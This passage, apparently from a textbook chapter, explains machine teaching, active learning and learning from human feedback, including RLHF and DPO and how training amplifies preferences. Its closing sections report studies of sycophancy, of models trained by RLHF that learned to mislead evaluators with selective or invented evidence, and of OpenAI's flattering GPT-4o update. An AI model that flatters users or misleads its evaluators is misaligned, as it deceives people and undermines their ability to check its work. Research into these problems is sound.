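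The advantage of extreme examples shrinks as teaching continues. An irrelevant feature remains a candidate only if it separates all the positive examples from all the negative ones, which soon becomes unlikely. With ten features and equal numbers of each label, Khan and colleagues' formula gives an expected c of 3 after two examples, 0.6 after four and 0.13 after six. The best positive example moves from 0.94 to 0.82 to 0.70. This progression is close to the easy-to-hard ordering that curriculum learning recommends.

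The participants' behaviour looks sensible under the model, but that doesn't prove they reasoned this way. A follow-up in Zhu's slides gives better evidence. People taught a threshold on lines, which have no irrelevant features, and 56% of them started at the boundary, as the theory predicts.

Zhu also notes that two examples would still be enough for an ideal teacher if she matched them on every irrelevant feature. At the clinic, she would show two messages that both arrived at night, one urgent and one not, so the program could not use the hour to tell them apart. People rarely teach this way unprompted.

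### Teaching people to teach

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested whether instructions help people teach. In their first experiment, 160 people recruited online taught a program to recognize a type of cartoon face. Each face had 8 or 16 two-valued features, only some of which determined its type. An angry face, for example, had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. The program kept all the rules that fit the examples and answered "Not sure" when those rules disagreed.

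The shortest way to teach such a rule has three parts:

1. Show one angry face.
2. Show another angry face with every irrelevant feature reversed, which proves that none of those features matter.
3. For each relevant feature, show a face that differs from an angry one in that feature alone.

With two relevant features out of 16, this takes four examples.

Half the participants received these steps as instructions. The others were only promised extra pay for teaching the best robot with the fewest examples. Without guidance, 17 of 80 people gave the program enough information to identify the rule, and one did so with the fewest possible examples. With guidance, 41 of 80 succeeded, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples. After the minimum number of examples, programs taught by guided participants classified 82% of faces correctly, compared with 39% for those taught without guidance.

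Almost half the guided teachers failed, even with the steps in front of them. Many had trouble remembering which feature they had already changed, and some made mistakes without noticing. In all, 57 of the 80 reported no problems.

Three further experiments gave people a looser hint, to vary the examples and include near misses. This also helped, though less than step-by-step instructions did on the face task. When people taught a program to separate polar bears from other animals, the hint improved the first few examples, but the groups with and without it both ended close to perfect. One popular near miss was a photograph of a panda, which was a borderline case for people but not for the program, because it compared only colours. Cakmak and Thomaz suspect that many teachers assume the machine learns as a person would.

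Their results therefore show only that people teach these particular programs badly. Whoever writes the instructions also has to know what the program needs, and for many practical learning problems nobody has an optimal teaching method.

### Sharing the choice

Cakmak and Thomaz suggest dividing the work between the person and the program. The person would show the first two angry faces, which most teachers found easy. The program would then change one feature at a time and ask about each result, so the person would not have to keep track of which features had been tested. This would still use the fewest possible examples.

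Some participants had already begun working with the program as partners, without being told to. Sixteen of the unguided teachers said they tested the program as they went, and some showed it a face only when it answered "Not sure". Testing showed them what the program had yet to learn, but it took a lot of time.

In DALL, a more elaborate interactive machine learning system by Li and colleagues, the user writes simple rules, for example that "agree with" signals support and that "not" before it signals opposition. DALL applies these rules to all the texts and selects those where the model is uncertain, the rules conflict or no rule applies. A language model then suggests labels and new rules, which the user can accept or correct. In a study with 36 participants, DALL was at least as accurate as the alternatives and took much less labelling time. One alternative was fully automatic labelling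 by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was several generations old by 2026, so the study can't show how DALL compares with current models working alone.

### The oracle makes mistakes

The halving procedure works this well only if every answer is right. Suppose the nurse wrongly answers "urgent" to the first question, about the message at 0.5. The program discards everything above 0.5, including the true threshold, and its estimate can never get closer than 0.12 to that threshold. If she errs on one question in twenty, about 40% of ten-question searches will contain at least one mistake. The technician could ask each question three times and keep the majority answer, which would cut the figure to about 7% and require 30 questions, still far fewer than 1,000.

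Repeated labelling helps only if the mistakes are accidental and independent. Uncertainty sampling selects cases near the decision boundary, where people may disagree because the case is truly unclear. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of comments about contested subjects but on over 90% of clear-cut ones.

The wording of the question matters too. When Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall judgement of hostility, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and, if so, whether it portrays them negatively. Agreement was then 0.43 to 0.49 on a closely related measure, which is still only moderate but suggests that some apparent human error comes from badly designed questions.

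A yes-or-no label also conveys very little information. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied two richer kinds of question on the task of learning whether words have positive or negative connotations. In a selection query, the annotator picks the most positive (or most negative) of several words and labels it. In a ranking query, the annotator orders all the words and marks where the positive ones end. A label has two possible answers, a selection among four words has eight, and a ranking of four words has 120.

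| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | About 95 minutes |
| Select from four words and label | 6.5 | 468 | About 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | About 55 minutes |

The ranking query cuts the number of answers by 85%, but each answer takes four times as long, so it saves no time over the selection query. The total times, which are the product of the other two columns, show that counting questions is a poor way to measure human effort. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues instead chose questions by the information gained per second. For this task, ranking ten words at once worked best, and learning time fell by more than 57% compared with active learning from labels alone.

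That figure combines real response times with simulated answers. Between 63 and 83 online participants supplied the times for each type of question, and the researchers generated the answers from existing ratings of the words. By their timing model, ranking ten words takes about 44 seconds. The simulation does not include fatigue, but an annotator may become slower or more careless after half an hour of ranking words. The best question also depends on the interface, since with different response times it would have been a choice between two words.

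### Does active learning beat random sampling?

Practitioners who use active learning mostly like it. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Among the 33 who described recent projects with human annotators, uncertainty sampling was the most common strategy, and 28 said they would use active learning again. The survey probably attracted enthusiasts, because the team had personally invited 601 people who had published on the subject. Respondents' satisfaction also doesn't show that labeling a random sample would have worked less well. Respondents complained that they couldn't estimate the savings in advance.

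Direct comparisons are less favourable to active learning. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) tested seven query strategies on ten language tasks and found that none was best on all of them. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) collects cases in which active learning matched or lost to random sampling. In one of these cases, Kholghi and colleagues (2018) compared seven strategies on environmental sound recordings and found that margin sampling was the only one that never beat the random baseline.

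The trouble tends to come when initial labels are few, batches are large, or the data change between training and use. With few labels, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are poor. On the severity scale, fifty questions asked one after another would halve the interval fifty times, but fifty evenly spaced questions asked in one batch would only divide it into 51 parts. If the strategy takes the fifty most uncertain messages, they may all lie close to the current estimate and give the program nearly the same information.

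A simple filter can sometimes provide much of the benefit of active learning. In *nnActive* (2025), a comparison on three-dimensional medical scans, every active-learning method outperformed plain random sampling, but random sampling that favoured the parts of the scan containing the structures of interest often did better than active learning. Hakimi and colleagues used a language model to reduce 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and within that pool active learning had no reliable advantage over random choice. When most of a pool is irrelevant, a good strategy avoids wasting labels on it, so there is less to gain once a filter has removed the irrelevant part.

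Active selection also has drawbacks. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it in chatbot training, where each label records which of two answers is better. Uncertainty-based selection gave little or no improvement over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed after training on random pairs. The labels came from other models, the largest chatbot had 7 billion parameters, and the team tried only one selection method. The result is still a good reason to run a random baseline before using a more complex method.

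### When a model writes the labels

Active learning is useful because human labels are scarce, but language models can now label data cheaply. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label all 25,974 comments. The 530 human labels in their active-learning condition cost $44, and a set of 3,800 cost $316. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels outperformed those trained on human labels on the same test set of about 1,020 human-labelled comments.

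*From Human Annotation to Automation* (2025) kept the active-learning loop but replaced the human annotator with a model. On one set of Arabic texts, a classifier needed 650 model-written labels to reach an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 750 human labels. Active learning can therefore be combined with model labelling, but there is little reason to choose examples carefully if a model can label the whole pool for less than a few hundred human labels cost.

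Practitioners were more doubtful. When Romberg and colleagues surveyed them in the winter of 2024–25, only 30% agreed that AI-generated training data was a viable solution for their own tasks. The survey predates GPT-5.2, but part of the doubt remains justified, because Hakimi and colleagues' result depended on giving the model the same two questions as the human annotators. Only GPT-5.2 with this two-question prompt matched the human balance between false alarms and misses. Other combinations of model and prompt flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition.

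The researchers could detect these differences because people had labelled the test set. People also wrote the definition of hostility that the model applied. On tasks like this one, where a capable model can already apply the concept, people's time is better spent writing the definition and labelling the test set than labelling thousands of training examples. The nurse's threshold is different because it reflects how her clinic handles patients, and a model can't apply it until she conveys it.

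## How human feedback changes a model

The nurse doesn't have to label messages in advance to convey how her clinic handles patients. If the clinic adds a program that drafts replies, she can give feedback on the drafts. What the program can learn from her depends on the kind of feedback she gives.

| Feedback | What the nurse does | What the learner gets | What the learner still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
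| Demonstration | Writes a reply herself | One good answer | Any verdict on its own answers |
| Correction | Rewrites the program's draft | A good answer in a situation the program produced | How bad the draft was |
| Rating | Presses thumbs up or thumbs down | A verdict on one action | What would have been better |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two drafts | The order of two answers | Whether either is any good |

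None of the four includes her reason. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people could write down their reason when they state a preference.

### Corrections on the learner's own path

When a program trained on demonstrations acts many times in a row, one mistake can lead to more. Suppose the clinic's program trains on transcripts of the nurse's interviews, then interviews patients itself, one question at a time. The nurse never asks a pointless question, so the transcripts contain no patients puzzled by one. If the program asks one, the conversation no longer resembles its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

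*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability ε per step in the situations an expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that each mistake can spoil. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the worst case is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

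Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has three steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches.
3. The learner retrains on all the data so far and returns to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an expert who decides whether she agrees with each action and, if not, "what should have been done instead". This is still supervision in the narrow sense, but the learner's own behaviour now determines which examples she labels. With DAgger, the bound on mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, rather than T², but only if an expert who took over after a mistake could soon recover. If one wrong move ruins everything that follows, the advantage may disappear.

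Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A human expert supplied the steering. When the learner trained only on the expert's laps, more laps did not improve it, because they were all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 data points each, the kart no longer fell off.

### What people mean by a rating

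A person can rate an action without knowing how to correct it, because she only has to recognize a good action. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches a program act and sends positive or negative signals as it goes. The program learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts her signal for action a in situation s, and it always takes the action with the highest prediction.

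People react late, so the program also needs a rule for matching each signal to an action. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) linked each signal to actions between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, and used a neural network for Ĥ so that the program could work from screen images. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play the Atari game Bowling, and six of the nine programs outscored their trainers. The programs' average score also passed that of a professional game tester. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the game's own score learned nothing useful in the same time. This is good evidence that people can teach a skill they lack, although it comes from a single game.

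*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that a person's verdict on an action depends on how well the learner is doing, whereas TAMER assumes that it stays the same. The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, but had scripted the dog's behaviour. Some participants first saw it perform badly, some moderately and some well. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route.

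The participants were apparently rating improvement. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog perform badly gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen a mediocre performance and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, treats a signal as an estimate of the advantage:

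A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual. V is the total to expect from behaving as usual from the start. Suppose the bad route is worth 2 to the trainer, the mediocre one 5 and the best one 8. A dog that usually takes the bad route then gets +3 for taking the mediocre one, while a dog that usually takes the best route gets −3. Once the dog has adopted the best route, that route's advantage, Q − V, is zero, so the trainer can stop praising the dog without undoing what it has learned.

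In TAMER, rewarding a correct action can undo earlier training, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed with a wheeled robot. They gave the robot a burst of rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and they gave it one more reward. This single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted value of staying still, and the robot drove off. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

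One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, but this doesn't show how well an ordinary user would do without a researcher's skill. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), that COACH can settle on sub-optimal behaviour under three types of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

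### Every response as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring these kinds of feedback into one framework. They treat each response as a choice from a set of options C, in which the person tends to pick what she wants more. A second ingredient, the grounding ψ, translates each option into something the machine could do. The probability that she picks option c is then

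P(c) = exp(α r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(α r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The reward r measures how much she wants a behaviour, and α measures how reliably she picks the better option. (At α = 0, she picks at random.) The learner sees only her choice and uses Bayes' rule to work back to r.

Each kind of feedback can be read as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two on the screen, and in a demonstration they are all the things the person could have done. A physical correction is a choice among the ways the person could have pushed the robot. Jeon and colleagues treat a rating of "good" as choosing what the machine did, and "bad" as choosing what the person had expected it to do. This fits the experiment with the dog. Even switching a robot off is informative, because the person could have let it continue.

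Suppose there are ten possible replies to a patient. The one the nurse wants has a reward of 1, and the other nine have a reward of 0. The program starts by giving each reply a 10% probability of being the one she wants, and α is 1. If she writes reply A herself, the probability that she wants A rises to 23%. If she only picks A over B, the probability of A rises to 15%, the probability of B falls to 5%, and the other eight stay at 10%.

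Later the comparison becomes more useful. If only A and B are still plausible, picking A raises its probability from 50% to 73%. A demonstration could do the same, but with α this low, the formula implies she writes one of the other eight replies about two-thirds of the time, which doesn't help separate A from B. Jeon and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations, where demonstrations were the best feedback early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined the two in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and their method outperformed pure imitation in seven of nine games.

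The framework depends on correctly identifying the options a person had, which Jeon and colleagues warn is risky when nobody can observe those options. Suppose the nurse approves a curt draft because she has thirty seconds before the next patient. If the program assumes she could have written a longer reply, it will infer that she likes curt ones.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of comparisons. It usually starts with a language model that developers have fine-tuned on demonstrations. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one or ranks them all.

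The developers then fit a reward model to these judgements. With only two options and α = 1, Jeon and colleagues' formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the same function as in the clinic's classifier. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. With a gap of 0, people split evenly. With a gap of 1, 73% prefer A, and with a gap of 3, 95% do.

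Nobody can observe r, so the reward model learns it by reducing the loss −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when she chooses B. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1. Training thus converts the share of votes into a gap between scores, and the gap is the same whether every rater leans mildly towards A or a quarter of them always choose B.

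Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual objective, which is to find the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers y to prompts x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from the starting model π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the new model gives, and it is 0 if the two models are identical. The penalty weight β sets the cost of drifting. Without a penalty, training can push the model towards answers unlike any the raters saw, where high scores may mean little. (This is over-optimization.)

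The model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's parameters. No person takes part in this stage, so a fixed set of human judgements can guide training on any number of new answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A smaller β makes the factor grow faster.

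### How training amplifies a preference

Take two answers, A and B, that the starting model gives equally often. A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, so people prefer A 73% of the time. If p is the probability that the trained model gives A, the objective is

p − β[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

With β = 0.5, this is 0.50 at p = 0.5, peaks at 0.72 when p is 0.88, and falls to 0.65 at p = 1. For any β, setting the slope to zero gives odds of e^(1/β) to 1 in favour of A, which is about 7 to 1 for β = 0.5 and 22,000 to 1 for β = 0.1. The table gives the probability of answer A after training for this case and two others.

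| Penalty weight β | 73% prefer A; even start | 51% prefer A; even start | 73% prefer A; starting model gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 51% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 52% | 45% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 60% | Over 99.9% |

Training thus turns a modest preference among people into a strong tendency in the model. The objective is to maximize reward, not to give answers in proportion to people's votes, and only the penalty limits how far the model shifts.

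Developers often want a model to favor the majority answer more strongly than its raters did. If 73% of raters pick the correct dose of a drug, a clinic's program shouldn't give the wrong dose to 27% of patients. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a misconception held by half the population should not appear in half of a model's answers. But on a question of taste or politics, the same effect can make a model rarely express a view held by a quarter of the population.

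Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". With no penalty, a 51-to-49 split in people's preferences becomes a 100-to-0 split in the model's answers. The bias persists even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, so hiring more raters would not remove it. Setting β to 1 reproduces people's preferences only if the starting model gives both answers equal probability, as the last column shows.

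Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best solution matches the proportions in the reward model. In their tests on two fairly small language models, the change reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. They add that stopping ordinary training early, before the model reaches the exact solution, weakens the effect but leaves the target biased.

Developers can also skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

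r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, using the same kind of loss as for a reward model. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO), and it uses exactly the same comparison data as RLHF, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). DPO is simpler to run than RLHF but has the same objective, so it also amplifies preferences.

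### From backflips to chatbots

RLHF first worked at scale on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and asked which was better. The learner never saw the true score. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the learner improved on most games and beat score-based training on one, but never got past the first level of Q*bert. Each result with human feedback came from a single run.

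Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds, so even the longest experiments needed only about five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the learner's behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest.

The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 of their own comparisons, in less than an hour. There is no obvious formula for a good backflip, and few people could control the robot well enough to demonstrate one, but people can easily see which of two attempts looks better.

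Five years later, OpenAI applied the same approach to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The demonstration data covered about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons each time. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

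Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Part of this gain came from training on demonstrations. InstructGPT beat a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time, which better measures what training on comparisons added.

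In tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

The contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices correctly predicted other contractors' choices 70% of the time, compared with 72% for the contractors whose choices they were trained on. Contractors who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT by similar margins. The preferences were therefore not limited to a few individuals, but Ouyang and colleagues say they had aligned the model with "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

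### When a model or a test gives the feedback

A language model following a written rubric can now make some of the comparisons that human raters used to make, as in Constitutional AI.

The rest of the mathematics doesn't depend on who made the comparisons, so training amplifies an AI judge's preferences too. Suppose the judge prefers a formal reply to an equally accurate friendly one 60% of the time. The reward gap between them is then 0.41. If the model starts out choosing each style half the time and β = 0.1, the trained model would be formal about 98% of the time.

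AI judges also change who has influence. An InstructGPT contractor who changed her mind about a ranking altered the data for one prompt out of 33,000, while someone who rewrites one principle in an AI judge's rubric may alter thousands of comparisons. This could make participation more meaningful, because a patient can read a principle and object to it more easily than she could a large set of rankings. But she needs a say in the wording, or the change just gives more power to whoever writes the rubric.

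When an automatic check supplies the reward, developers don't need raters or a reward model. The formula for the exact solution still applies if code gets a reward of 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing. If 20% of a model's answers to a problem pass at the start, 65% will pass after training with β = 0.5. This amplification is welcome if the tests measure what the user wants. A check on the clinic's replies could confirm that the telephone number is correct, but not whether a frightened patient would find the message reassuring.

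Christiano and colleagues compared human feedback with feedback from a program that answered each question by choosing the clip with the higher true score. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On most of the Atari games, they were similar or slightly worse. The researchers suspected that mistakes, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours caused the shortfall.

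Human feedback trained the learner better than the official score did on two tasks. For a four-legged robot, raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their preferences guided the learner better than the score's bonus for staying upright. In the driving game Enduro, the learner rarely overtook another car by chance, and the score rewarded only successful overtaking, but raters rewarded any progress towards it. People are a slow and somewhat noisy substitute for a good score, but they can add information that the score leaves out.

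Checking an AI judge also takes human comparisons, though far fewer than training does. If raters and the judge both assess 400 pairs of answers, the clinic can estimate how often they agree to within four or five percentage points. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so perfect agreement would be the wrong target. The clinic should also look at where the disagreements fall, because a judge that matches the nurse on routine messages but errs on urgent ones could still have a high agreement rate.

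## When human feedback teaches the wrong thing

A reward model that matches the clinic's nurse perfectly is only as good as her judgements. The argument that human feedback aligns a model with what people want has three premises:

1. People's judgements of outputs track what they want.
2. The reward model captures those judgements.
3. Optimization preserves the match, so answers with higher scores really are better.

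The premises can fail separately, so fixing one does not fix the others. More careful raters won't help if the reward model misrepresents their judgements, and even a perfect model of careless ratings will reproduce the raters' mistakes. "What people want" is also ambiguous. The nurse may approve a draft after ten seconds and reject it once she has read the patient's file. The clinic cares about her informed judgement, but the training data may contain only the quick one.

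### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a patient who tells a clinic's chatbot that antibiotics will cure his cold may prefer a reply that agrees with him to one that corrects him.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Hesitantly suggesting a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 by up to 27%.

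The team then looked for a cause in 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a logistic regression used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and people also favoured truthful answers, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

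Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these rates apply to unusually persuasive falsehoods.

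Training amplifies raters' preferences, so even a slight lean towards agreement matters. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal, the implied reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e⁴, or about 55. A model that initially agreed half the time will then agree about 98% of the time. If raters chose the agreeing answer only 45% of the time, the same training would reduce the model's rate of agreement to about 2%. It is therefore important to know which way raters lean when the user is wrong.

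*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three sets of human comparisons. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The margin in the table is how many percentage points more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The third column leaves out ties, which were the most common result.

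| Data set | Who judged | More agreeable answer won | Margin, valid factual claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 59% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 59% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Two of the data sets lean towards agreement slightly more than the example does, but part of that lean is harmless because it comes from cases where the user was right. The data sets differ most on invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured pushback. The feedback therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what task they are given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a reward model could learn from the valid claims to reward agreement in general.

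Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models were on average about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. Preference training raised their sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

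The result weakens the case against human ratings, though it covers only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO or a similar method. The ratings may still be partly responsible, because although Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, they pointed out that a reward model that strongly penalized it should have trained it away. Developers probably need to fix their fine-tuning examples as well as their ratings.

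### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models are still sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with different standing instructions. With no special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views on a survey about language technology 71.7% of the time, and its accuracy on factual questions after repeated challenges was 59.6%. Instructions to put accuracy first raised that accuracy to 81.9%, and instructions to agree with the user cut it to 8.7%.

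Nearly 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions above the default. The policy topics were matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so the study provides little evidence about how people react when a model corrects a factual error. In the email task, the final drafts were about equally good whichever version people had used. A developer who chose a model by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate version without getting better emails.

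No reliable overall rate of sycophancy exists for 2026 models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test of seven model families. When a user simply stated a wrong belief, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points to evidence that the measured rate changes substantially if the user asks a question instead of asserting something. It also notes that researchers usually rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human perception.

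### Approval without correctness

Raters can also fail because they can't tell which answer is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether models learn to exploit this weakness during training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The team compared the groups' verdicts on outputs the models produced before and after RLHF.

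| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators became less accurate than chance. The reading model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

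Both models had about 7 billion parameters. The programming reward only imitated human checking. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The time limits also made the evaluators' job harder. For the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Human judgement can therefore be good enough, but a developer would have to pay for much slower work.

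### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

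The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects, so this well-known case is limited evidence about thumbs-up data.

The case is stronger evidence about testing. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this trial had the same weakness as the new reward because it also measured approval. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had noticed a problem but had no authority to stop the release. OpenAI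 has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

### When annotators disagree

Even if every rater knows what she wants, one reward model may be unable to represent all their preferences. It gives each answer a single score, which can't reflect how preferences differ between groups.

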